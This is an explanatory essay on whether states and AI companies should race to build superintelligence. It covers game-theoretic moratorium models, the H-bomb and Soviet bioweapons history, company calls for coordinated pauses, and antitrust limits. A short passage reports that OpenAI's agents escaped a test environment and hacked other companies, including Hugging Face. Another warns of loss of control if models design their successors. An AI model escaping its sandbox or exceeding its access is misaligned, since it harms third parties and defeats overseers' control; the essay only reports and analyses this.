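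Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race no matter what. They consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because a state's restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

### When would states choose a moratorium?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would have to be for self-interested states to stop racing. Their model has a frontrunner and a laggard, each of which either races or pauses. A racing state's system has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A pausing state is slower, but its system is perfectly safe. The outcome depends on four variables:

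- Δ, the capability gap between the two states.
- *W*, the winner's advantage, between 0 and 1. The winner of a safe race gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*.
- *C*, the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence to each state, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- σ, the uncertainty, which makes the winner depend less on capability and speed.

If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a state that pauses is worth as much as an extra 0.15 of capability. Let *b* be the chance that the other state wins when both make the same choice. A state prefers to join a rival's pause if

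C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × b − 1,

and prefers to pause even while its rival races if

C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × b − 1.

With *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, these formulas give the following minimum values of *C*:

| Capability gap | Frontrunner joins a pause | Laggard joins a pause | Frontrunner pauses regardless | Laggard pauses regardless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
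| 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

When the gap between the frontrunner and the laggard is 0.1, both states race if the harm from a catastrophe is below 2.8, because the laggard will not join a pause. Between 2.8 and 4.3, they are in a trust dilemma, where each prefers to pause if the other pauses but to race if the other races. Above 4.3, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers to pause too.

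At a gap of 0.2, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it in the range from 1.4 to 3.6. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion", and it is the outcome that opponents of a one-sided pause fear. Racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

Falling costs may help followers close the gap. In this model, as the gap shrinks from 0.2 to zero, the frontrunner becomes much less willing to pause alone, and its threshold for doing so rises from 1.4 to 8.9. But a joint pause becomes easier to keep, because the laggard's threshold for joining falls from 3.6 to 1.6. Between equals, the threshold for a joint pause drops to about 0.8 if either the winner's advantage is reduced to 0.7 or the uncertainty is raised to 0.2.

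These thresholds are low for anyone who thinks an uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, since 1.6 means only that a catastrophe is somewhat worse than a safe win is good. They are low partly because the model assumes that states that pause still go on to build superintelligence, and that the result is always safe. If a pause made the system only 95% safe, with a correspondingly smaller loss of speed, the threshold between equals would rise from 1.6 to about 2.0. Roussel and colleagues also interpret σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always wins.

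Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control over AI as damaging. Their evidence includes polls, a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit, and the AI safety institutes that several governments then founded. This evidence shows growing concern, but a government can fund a safety institute without being willing to delay its own AI. Roussel and colleagues also expect a moratorium to be harder to sustain as more states become able to build AI, which happens as costs fall.

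A leader can often be more careful without stopping. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander estimates that the United States has about ten times China's compute and that concrete safety demands would cost perhaps 1–2%. Precautions that small would barely change a tenfold lead. This doesn't settle whether the leader should accept a delay of years, and Alexander notes that most people who discuss a full pause want China to pause as well.

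In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh also find that racing is the only stable outcome when risk is low and is not stable when risk is high. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are stable. In their model of two firms, danger arises when the most capable AI gets ahead of safety research, which advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. Firms show restraint by "pacing", or moving no faster than safety research.

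Each unit of capability raises a firm's own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. In the simplest case, getting ahead of safety brings a constant risk of disaster, λ per unit of time. Firms can sustain pacing if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β),

where the right-hand side is the growth in profit that both give up by slowing down together. Permanent racing stops being stable once λ exceeds (1 − g)α, the growth a leader gives up if it slows down alone. With α = 2 and β = 1, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1 if safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, but 0.1 and 0.2 if it moves at nine tenths. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier, because pacing costs the firms less growth.

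In this model, a leader that slows down lets its rival catch up, and then the two advance together. A state would be reluctant to do that if it feared its rival might gain a decisive advantage. The model has no final prize, only profits that depend on relative capability, so it fits Prasad and Welch's endless race better than a race to superintelligence.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, consider firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point at which the danger of continuing outweighs the profit from pulling ahead of a rival that has stopped. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and want to stop too. The argument also works for more than two firms, which matters if falling costs bring in new ones.

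If firms take a long time to learn that a rival has stopped, however, each may keep racing until disaster strikes. The same happens if each strongly suspects that the other will never stop. When trust is moderate, faster detection can even do harm, because each firm is tempted to let the other stop first.

### Can building first bring rivals forward?

*‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* (2024) argues that the leader's actions affect the rival's timeline, which this section has so far treated as independent of them. A country that builds AGI a year or two before China shows China that it is possible, reveals a good deal about how to do it and gives China an urgent reason to try. The essay challenges advocates of racing to explain how they would use their lead. They could cripple the Chinese projects by hacking, seek a ban enforced by air strikes, share the technology, or enjoy the economic growth until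 China caught up. Only the first two would preserve the monopoly, and the essay expresses doubt that a government would carry out either.

Waiting makes the most sense against a rival that prefers to follow. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises Alexander as saying that China has a "fast follow" strategy focused on applications. Suppose such a follower would need four years to build superintelligence independently, but only one year to copy an existing system. A leader that builds today has a one-year lead. If it instead spends three years on safety and then builds, it still has a one-year lead, because the follower can't have superintelligence before year four, whether it copies the leader's system or builds its own.

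The example assumes that the leader knows when the follower will be ready, and a leader that guesses wrong could come second. It also assumes that copying takes a year, but rivals matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. A leader that kept its superintelligence secret might stay ahead for longer, though Katzke and Futerman argue that secrecy on that scale is unlikely to last.

A leader that starts racing may also create the competitor it fears, by convincing a rival that isn't yet racing that it has no choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that there was not yet a race to AGI, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries and many of the best models were open-weight. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports evidence that American talk of a race misrepresents China's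 priorities and undermines cooperation.

But a rival without a crash programme today may start one later, when it costs less. If being the only one with superintelligence for a year is enough to secure a decisive advantage, it hardly matters that the rival starts to hurry. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that being "months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind."

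### Does everyone's hurry show that hurrying pays?

AI companies say they are racing, and they are moving fast. Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that this does not make speed the best selfish strategy. Companies can compete hard and still be making a mistake, like chess champions who play chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. She compares AI developers to cities, each hurrying to pull a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies do the same. The horses may contain treasure or enemy soldiers, and a city can't find out which by watching the others pull.

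Grace cares about the distinction because people use the supposed race to justify endangering others. They also use it to dismiss agreements, arguing that nothing will stop rivals from trying to win. Both arguments hold only if hurrying actually benefits those who do it. If rivals are hurrying by mistake, someone might be able to persuade them to stop.

Competitors' choices are still some evidence about whether building early is worthwhile, since the people running AI companies know a lot about the technology. But a founder may gain wealth and fame from a gamble that is bad for the country as a whole, and in that case the founder's hurry is only weak evidence about what is good for the country.

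A rival that races by mistake can still be dangerous. In a trust dilemma, a state that expects its rival to race does better to race too, even if both would be better off stopping. Grace's Trojan horse argument is a reason not to race in response only if AI is so likely to end in catastrophe that a state should hold off whatever its rivals do. In Roussel and colleagues' model, equally matched states reach that point only when a catastrophe is about nine times as bad as a safe win is good.

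### Where the two sides part

Both sides can accept that the cost of building AI will keep falling, but they disagree about how much a lead of a few months is worth. Aschenbrenner expects such a lead to be permanent, while Alexander expects the follower to have only a slightly worse AI unless progress suddenly explodes.

They also disagree about how much a delay would improve safety. Some advocates of racing think that researchers learn to control AI mainly by working with the most capable systems, so slowing development also slows safety research. In the two-period example, waiting raises the chance of a safe system from 0.7 to 0.9. If waiting raised that chance only to 0.75, with second place worth 0.2, a developer should build now once the chance of being beaten exceeded 8%. One able rival would be enough to push the chance above that level.

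Writers also disagree about whether a rival would hold back if the other side did. Aschenbrenner thinks breaking an agreement would be too easy and too tempting for any treaty to last. Katzke and Futerman think a project large enough to build superintelligence would be very hard to hide, and that a rival who understood the dangers would have little reason to start one.

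## What happened when nuclear and biological weapons became easier to build?

Governments have built weapons early because they feared a rival would build them, though this was never their only reason. Some of those weapons became easier to make over time, but far fewer countries built nuclear weapons than officials had feared, even after many more became able to.

### The Manhattan Project

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had largely drafted. In it, Einstein warned that fission might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Many of the refugee scientists who later joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build a bomb, feared that Hitler would get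 one first.

Germany never came close to building an atomic bomb. In 1942 its army decided that a bomb would take too long to affect the war, and research continued only on a small scale. Allied investigators learned this from papers they found in Strasbourg in November 1944. Joseph Rotblat, who had worked on the Allied bomb because he feared a German one, left the Los Alamos laboratory soon afterwards, but almost all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Manhattan Project tested its first bomb in July.

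By then the United States had spent nearly $2 billion, was still fighting Japan and had begun to worry about Soviet power after the war. It had started the project because it feared a rival, and it continued after learning that the rival was far behind. An AI developer in the same position might also continue, because its investors and customers would want it to.

### The hydrogen bomb

The American monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. Most American atomic scientists had estimated in 1945 that this would take four or five years, and it took four years and six weeks. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York (1975) recalls that nearly everyone in government was surprised anyway. Many officials had forgotten the estimates or had never heard of them.

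One proposed response was a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, or "super", which uses an atomic bomb to ignite a much larger fusion explosion. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American programme, asked its General Advisory Committee of scientists whether to go ahead. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, chaired the committee. In October 1949 the General Advisory Committee (1949) advised against it. None of the eight members present supported a crash programme, even though they gave a determined effort a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years.

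Six of them wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to build it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, proposed inviting other countries to make the same pledge, and thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by anyone who broke it. All eight had considered that the Soviet Union might go ahead regardless. The six argued that an American super would not deter the Soviets from building one. They also argued that the large American stock of atomic bombs could answer a Soviet super about as well as another super could, which implied that building first gave little advantage.

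Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, disagreed completely. In his November 1949 letter, *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*, he calculated that one large super would devastate as much area as 143 atomic bombs. He saw no use in detecting Soviet progress if the United States was already too far behind to catch up. He also distrusted a pledge without inspections, because small, hard-to-find reactors could produce the tritium the weapon needed. "If we let Russia get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain," he wrote, whereas he thought getting it first left some chance of survival. McMahon accepted that arms races lead to war, and urged Truman to use the prospect of the super to press for international control.

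The Joint Chiefs of Staff also argued that the Soviet Union would build the hydrogen bomb and that the United States should do so first, according to *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work on the bomb would continue and ordered a review of American strategy. His order, quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, cites the "possible thermonuclear bomb capability of the Soviet Union". According to an article in The New York Review of Books, he secretly ordered an all-out effort to build the bomb in March, and neither government had raised the idea of mutual restraint with the other.

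Truman faced pressure from his own military as well as from the Soviet threat. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* reports that he complained the military establishment was "blitzing" him into developing the bomb, though he seems to have had little doubt about what he would decide.

Truman's advisers were right to expect a Soviet hydrogen bomb programme. York found that both countries began high-priority work at about the same time, between late 1949 and early 1950. But he argues that the United States could have waited safely. In his two alternative histories, the United States starts a crash programme only after August 1953, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. That bomb was no more powerful than the largest American atomic bomb, tested nine months earlier.

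| | First American superbomb | First Soviet superbomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's worst plausible case | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable case | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |

In York's worst case, the two countries would have finished within months of each other. He thinks this would hardly have mattered, because turning a prototype into a large arsenal takes years and the United States had more production capacity. In the case he considers most probable, American restraint would have slowed the Soviet Union down, because Soviet scientists learned from the 1952 test that a far better design existed, and its fallout may have given them clues to how it worked. York was writing long before the Soviet archives opened, so he had to guess how Soviet scientists had reached their design. If he was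 right, the United States sped up the Soviet bomb by building its own first.

In 1951, Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam worked out how to make the hydrogen bomb practical. According to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*, Oppenheimer then dropped his opposition to it, largely because he thought the Soviet Union would inevitably build one. The weapon was no less destructive than before, but once it was clearly feasible, he no longer saw much point in abstaining.

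### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in April 1972, banned countries from developing, making or keeping them. A British draft would also have banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but the two superpowers removed both provisions.

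The Soviet leadership had approved a huge expansion of its own programme a few months before signing. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) describes a network of 40 to 50 research and production sites. By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents for use as weapons, and some of its factories could have begun making thousands of tons within a year of the order.

Historians disagree about how far Soviet leaders acted from a belief that the United States was cheating. Even after Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that the American programme was continuing in secret. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the Soviet programme, thought this deception might have led to a massive expansion of Soviet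 work on anthrax. But Leitenberg told Congress in 2014 that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He relied on interviews with former officials and scientists, and on Communist Party documents that never mention the deception. Those documents date from 1986 onwards, so the omission is weak evidence about a decision made in 1971.

Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, still considers distrust of Nixon's announcement an important factor. Soviet weapons scientists had to attend security briefings where officers told them the Americans were still developing biological weapons. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials must have known this was false.

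Some of the people who warned about American weapons had other reasons for wanting a Soviet programme. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money to modernise Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind after the state suppressed genetics for decades. He persuaded the leadership that the United States was likely to use genetic engineering to make new weapons. Colleagues said he remarked that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support."

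The Soviet Union had already started its first biological weapons programme in 1928, when no other country had one. Belief in American cheating probably helped advocates of the expansion win over doubters, but it is unlikely to have been the main cause of the expansion. The case also gives a reason to be wary of evidence that a rival is racing, since the people who supply it may benefit from a race.

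The United States suffered no obvious harm from giving up biological weapons, even though its main rival was free to build them and did. It still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the White House, had also argued that American research could show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Soviet programme supports his worry about copying. Leitenberg notes that nearly all its research after 1972 followed lines already visible in the earlier American programme, some of whose technical details the US military had carelessly published.

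### Designing a bomb becomes easy

Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) recounts that by the spring of 1964 four countries had nuclear weapons and China was about to become the fifth. In the Nth Country Experiment, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California tested whether a country with few resources could design a bomb without access to secrets. It gave the task to two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original two left in 1966.

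The National Security Archive (2025) has published declassified records of the experiment. The physicists could use only public sources. They had to communicate with the supervising committee in writing, so that nobody's facial expression could reveal that they were on the right track. They chose to design a plutonium bomb, although they knew that a simpler uranium bomb would have taken much less time.

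The physicists finished in three years, after about three person-years of work. Their design was detailed enough for a machine shop to make the device, and one of them recalled hearing that the explosion would have been on the scale of Hiroshima. Unlike the wartime scientists, they knew that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of published research on explosives, shock waves and reactors. The Livermore designer James Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these were in the top quarter of new American PhDs.

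The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012), points out that designing a bomb on paper is trivial compared with producing the nuclear material, shaping the parts and assembling them without getting killed. The experiment's final report estimated that a reactor and processing plants to produce the plutonium would cost about $60 million to build, or roughly $600 million in today's money, and another $10 million a year to run. Many industrial countries could have afforded these plants in 1967. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about sixty times as much to build, in today's money.

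Uranium bombs became easier to make too. A bomb needs uranium with an unusually high share of one isotope, uranium-235. R. Gordon Arneson, who worked on atomic energy at the State Department, recalled in a Truman Library interview that the wartime plants for separating it were huge. A gas centrifuge separates the isotopes by spinning uranium gas at very high speed, which pushes the heavier ones outwards. Centrifuges need only a few per cent of the electricity the older gaseous-diffusion plants used, and a country can start with a small hall of them and add more.

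Centrifuge technology spread partly through theft. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch contractor, took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan, which used them to enrich uranium for its bombs. Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and Iran has enriched uranium but not built a bomb. North Korea built one, but its first test, in 2006, used plutonium.

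### Fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Five countries had the bomb by the end of 1964, nineteen years after the first test. In the 62 years since, only five more have built one: Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa later dismantled its weapons, which leaves nine nuclear states today, and no country has joined them since 2006.

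Kennedy was warning about what might happen if governments did nothing, as part of an effort to prevent it. The danger may therefore have been real even though few states have nuclear weapons today. But their small number shows that how many countries can build a weapon can be a very poor guide to how many will.

The countries that already had the bomb built many more. McMahon predicted in 1949 that each hydrogen bomb would cost much less once production began. The world now has about 12,300 nuclear warheads, according to the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, and the United States and Russia own most of them. In the terms used for AI, the performance effect was very large, while the access effect gave many countries the option of building nuclear weapons, which they chose not to do.

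### Why able states held back

Some countries relied on a nuclear ally. Japan keeps more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium on its territory, enough for about a thousand bombs, and has had nuclear-armed neighbours for over sixty years. It has not built a bomb, mainly because the United States has promised to defend it. South Korea and Taiwan began secret weapons work in the 1970s and stopped under American pressure. They depended on the United States for their security, so losing its support was a serious threat.

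Alliances did not stop every country from building nuclear weapons. American officials tried to limit Britain's weapons programme in the late 1940s, but Arneson later thought this had been unrealistic because the British "weren't going to be held back by anybody". France also built a bomb despite American protection.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, gave most other countries a reason to believe that their neighbours were holding back. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections, in return for help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise from the nuclear-armed states to work towards disarmament. Argentina and Brazil, regional rivals that had both developed ways to enrich uranium, agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's facilities, and neither has built a bomb. This resembles the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman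 describe.

Using force to stop nuclear programmes has had mixed results. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger and more secret programme. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. In 1969 Soviet officials asked foreigners how they would react to an attack on China's nuclear installations, but the Soviet Union never carried one out.

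Other countries decided that they had little to gain from nuclear weapons. Sweden worked towards a bomb in the 1950s but gave up in the 1960s, when its armed forces preferred to spend the money on conventional weapons. Biological weapons were even less attractive to most governments because they are hard to control and unreliable in battle. They have also proved difficult for small groups to make. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had ample money and trained scientists, but the anthrax it sprayed over part of Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain and injured nobody.

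Most of these countries had several reasons to hold back at once, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Restraint was weakest in countries that felt threatened and had no ally they trusted to protect them. India built a bomb largely because of China, and Pakistan built one because India had. In these cases fear did lead one country after another to build the bomb, as expected, but this stopped after a few countries.

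### How far the comparison carries

However good the published designs become, each nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or a larger amount of enriched uranium, and inspectors can count this material. Khan's stolen designs saved Pakistan years of research, but the country still had to build thousands of centrifuges. Chips are a similar physical constraint on training a frontier AI model, but anyone who obtains the finished parameters can copy them as often as they like, which a thief cannot do with a stolen bomb.

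AI also differs from nuclear weapons because a leader in AI can use its best model to improve the next one, whereas a bomb doesn't help its owner design another. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years, but it had only about fifty bombs as late as 1948, and the monopoly did nothing to slow Soviet research. A four-year lead in AI might grow instead of disappearing.

The advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb relied on the ability of a country in second place to retaliate. If superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive advantage, a follower would have no comparable way to retaliate, and McMahon's argument would be much stronger than it was in 1949. If the advantage is smaller, the nuclear comparison supports waiting. Hunter Ash also points out that a state can own a bomb without firing it but may not be able to own an AGI without using it.

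Most countries lost very little money by giving up nuclear weapons, because a bomb earns nothing and they could still have nuclear power stations. This is one of the main reasons why so few of the countries that could build a bomb did so. It doesn't apply to AI companies, which sell the same models that might become dangerous and would lose much of their revenue if they held back.

Ferguson compares America's present lead in AI with its atomic monopoly from 1945 to 1949. He thinks China should want to negotiate now, because it is behind and has reason to fear an American attack. The Soviet Union was also behind, but it refused to discuss limits until it had caught up. Arneson recalls Nikita Khrushchev later admitting that he had rejected inspections because they would have revealed how weak his country was.

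In some ways, biological weapons resemble AI more closely than nuclear weapons do. Microbes multiply, so a small stolen sample can be enough, and much of the equipment for growing them also has civilian uses. The Soviet programme used this overlap as cover, and an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat ran a large part of it. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after the director of one of its institutes defected in 1989, seventeen years after the Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons.

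## Do AI companies and governments act on this reasoning today?

In 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all said that the world might need to slow AI development, but all three companies kept building. Anthropic and many employees of the other two gave the reason that the argument for building first predicts: a company that slowed down alone would fall behind its rivals. A company that cared only about profit could give the same reason, so the companies' actions and what they stand to gain are also relevant evidence.

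### Pausing only if others do

Anthropic has explained its position in the most detail. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* in June 2026, when its model Claude was producing more than 80% of the company's new code. They warn that if AI systems begin to design their own successors, faults in today's models could grow with each generation until people lose control. They think a slowdown would probably be good if it worked, but the least cautious developers could catch up if only the careful ones slowed down. They write that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else.

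Favaro and Clark expect that Anthropic would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-funded companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check on the others. They would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Favaro and Clark think a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a company that secretly kept training could take the lead.

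Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing, whatever the others do. Anthropic describes something closer to Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the others do. If Anthropic is right, a reliable way to check on rivals might be enough to stop the race. In a prisoner's dilemma, the companies would also need a way to punish cheating. But Anthropic doesn't have to act on its promise until such checks exist, so nobody can yet tell whether it would keep it.

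On 28 July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories write that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They add that society may need to buy time, but that each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing all frontier AI development at once.

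The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as well. According to a count on the first evening, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Willison gives a later total of 1,324.

None of the signatories asked their employers to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Fortune "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party making sure that everyone did. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could kill everyone, thought the wording far too mild.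 He argued that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once.

OpenAI's leaders want an international body that could slow frontier development, and they also want to automate AI research (Altman and Pachocki, 2026, *Built for broad benefit*). They expect AI to be doing a significant share of OpenAI's research by March 2028, and argue that researchers will need its help to make AI safe. If they are right, a pause on building AI that is better at research would also slow safety work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July that he had discussed the need to pace development with White House officials, and that OpenAI had helped word the employees' statement.

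Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, refused to sign a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. He thought a pause was useless unless the whole world joined, including China. He also argued that a ten-year moratorium could make things worse, because chips would keep improving and a programmer in a garage might end up with the computing power of a data centre. This argument uses the access effect as a reason not to pause, and it applies mainly to a pause that doesn't restrict hardware.

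By July 2026 Hassabis was proposing a US watchdog that could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Companies would give the watchdog new models 30 days before launch, Semafor reports. The watchdog's tests would be voluntary at first and mandatory later, according to The Decoder. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) describes a conversation in which Hassabis also complained of a "race to the bottom" among the leading developers.

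### Would a lone pause achieve more than the companies say?

Some critics of Anthropic think the company underestimates what it could achieve by stopping alone. In April 2026 it announced Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding security flaws, and withheld it from the public. The head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency responded by calling for a German AI safety institute. Axios reports that the news prompted the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry. The critics argue that a three-month halt to all work on more capable models, with outsiders invited to verify it, would alarm governments far more and put pressure on rivals whose leaders say they would like to slow down together.

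Others reply that a company can pause like this only once, and that it should wait until more researchers elsewhere are worried. Anthropic had a specific reason for withholding Mythos Preview that outsiders could understand. If it paused over a general worry and restarted three months later having achieved little, people might take its next warning less seriously.

How damaging a three-month pause would be depends on the size of the lead. Estimates of how far followers trail the leading US models range from six weeks to ten months. A three-month pause would use up the whole lead on the shortest estimate, but less than a third of it on the longest. Anthropic's American rivals are even closer behind, and one might overtake it within weeks.

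In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. This shows that a leading company can stop on its own, at least for a short time, when it has an urgent reason. It is weak evidence about a longer pause meant to persuade others, because OpenAI was responding to its own failure.

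### Does the call for a pause serve the leader?

A pause would suit a company that is already ahead. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, only days before its appeal. Fortune (2026) makes the same connection. Investors might like to hear that a company's models are nearly able to improve themselves, but they have less reason to like a promise to stop improving them.

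Anthropic has also asked for measures that would slow competitors trying to catch up with it. Willison reports that in July Amodei called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation and warned that authoritarian governments might build better models than the United States. Amodei also denied ever having wanted to ban open-weight models. Less distillation would protect Anthropic's sales, but someone who sincerely feared that reckless competitors would catch up would also ask for it.

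Who gains from a pause depends on which developers it covers. A pause that stopped every developer would preserve the leader's lead, but one that covered only developers near the frontier, as Anthropic's wording suggests, would let those further behind keep catching up. Anthropic would therefore give up some of its advantage under the arrangement it describes, unless limits on chips and distillation held those developers back.

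OpenAI's record is harder to reconcile with its support for pacing. In August 2025 its president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million. Transformer reports that the fund backs candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and opposes policies that it thinks would help China gain AI superiority. OpenAI may have changed its mind by the following summer, when the Hugging Face breach alarmed even Altman. But the election spending is stronger evidence of its position than its endorsement of tools that don't exist yet, because the endorsement cost nothing.

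### Why an agreement to pause might be illegal

Even if the companies trusted one another, American competition law might stop them from agreeing to pause. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explains that the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition, but they normally treat an agreement to limit output as illegal whatever the reason for it. If AI companies agreed to stop developing and releasing products, a court might well see that as limiting output.

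Felstead considers a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. A developer whose model fails stops work on it and tells the others, who pause work on similar models until someone finds a way to make them safe. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, because there is no agreement, and high if the companies sign a formal one. Contracts with a shared auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses, carry a risk between the two.

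Promises, notifications, checks and penalties would make a pause more credible, but they would also help a court establish that the companies had made an illegal agreement. A company that pauses alone, without these measures, therefore takes the least legal risk but gives its rivals the least reason to trust the pause. Such a pause may also do the least good, since in Gan's model one company's restraint achieved far less than all three companies moving at the same speed.

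Companies could argue that a pause protects the public, but the Supreme Court has rejected a similar defence. An engineers' association argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings, and the court treated this as an attack on the law itself. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic about AI, because the people most at risk have no part in the deal. A company would still face years of litigation, with damages set at three times the harm.

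US competition authorities could issue guidance on which safety agreements they would accept, but this would not bind state attorneys general. Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop at certain thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. He considers this the least likely option in the near term.

### Washington's reasons for racing

American officials have used the argument for building first to justify holding China back. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips, partly because some officials believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. The strategy was to make AI more expensive for China to build, as well as to build quickly at home.

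The Trump administration also talks about a race, but several of its officials define winning differently. Its 2025 AI Action Plan describes the United States as racing for "global dominance" in AI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. If the goal is market share, a rival that catches up later would take some sales from American companies but wouldn't gain a decisive advantage. The United States would then have a reason to sell chips and software widely, but little reason to take risks with safety.

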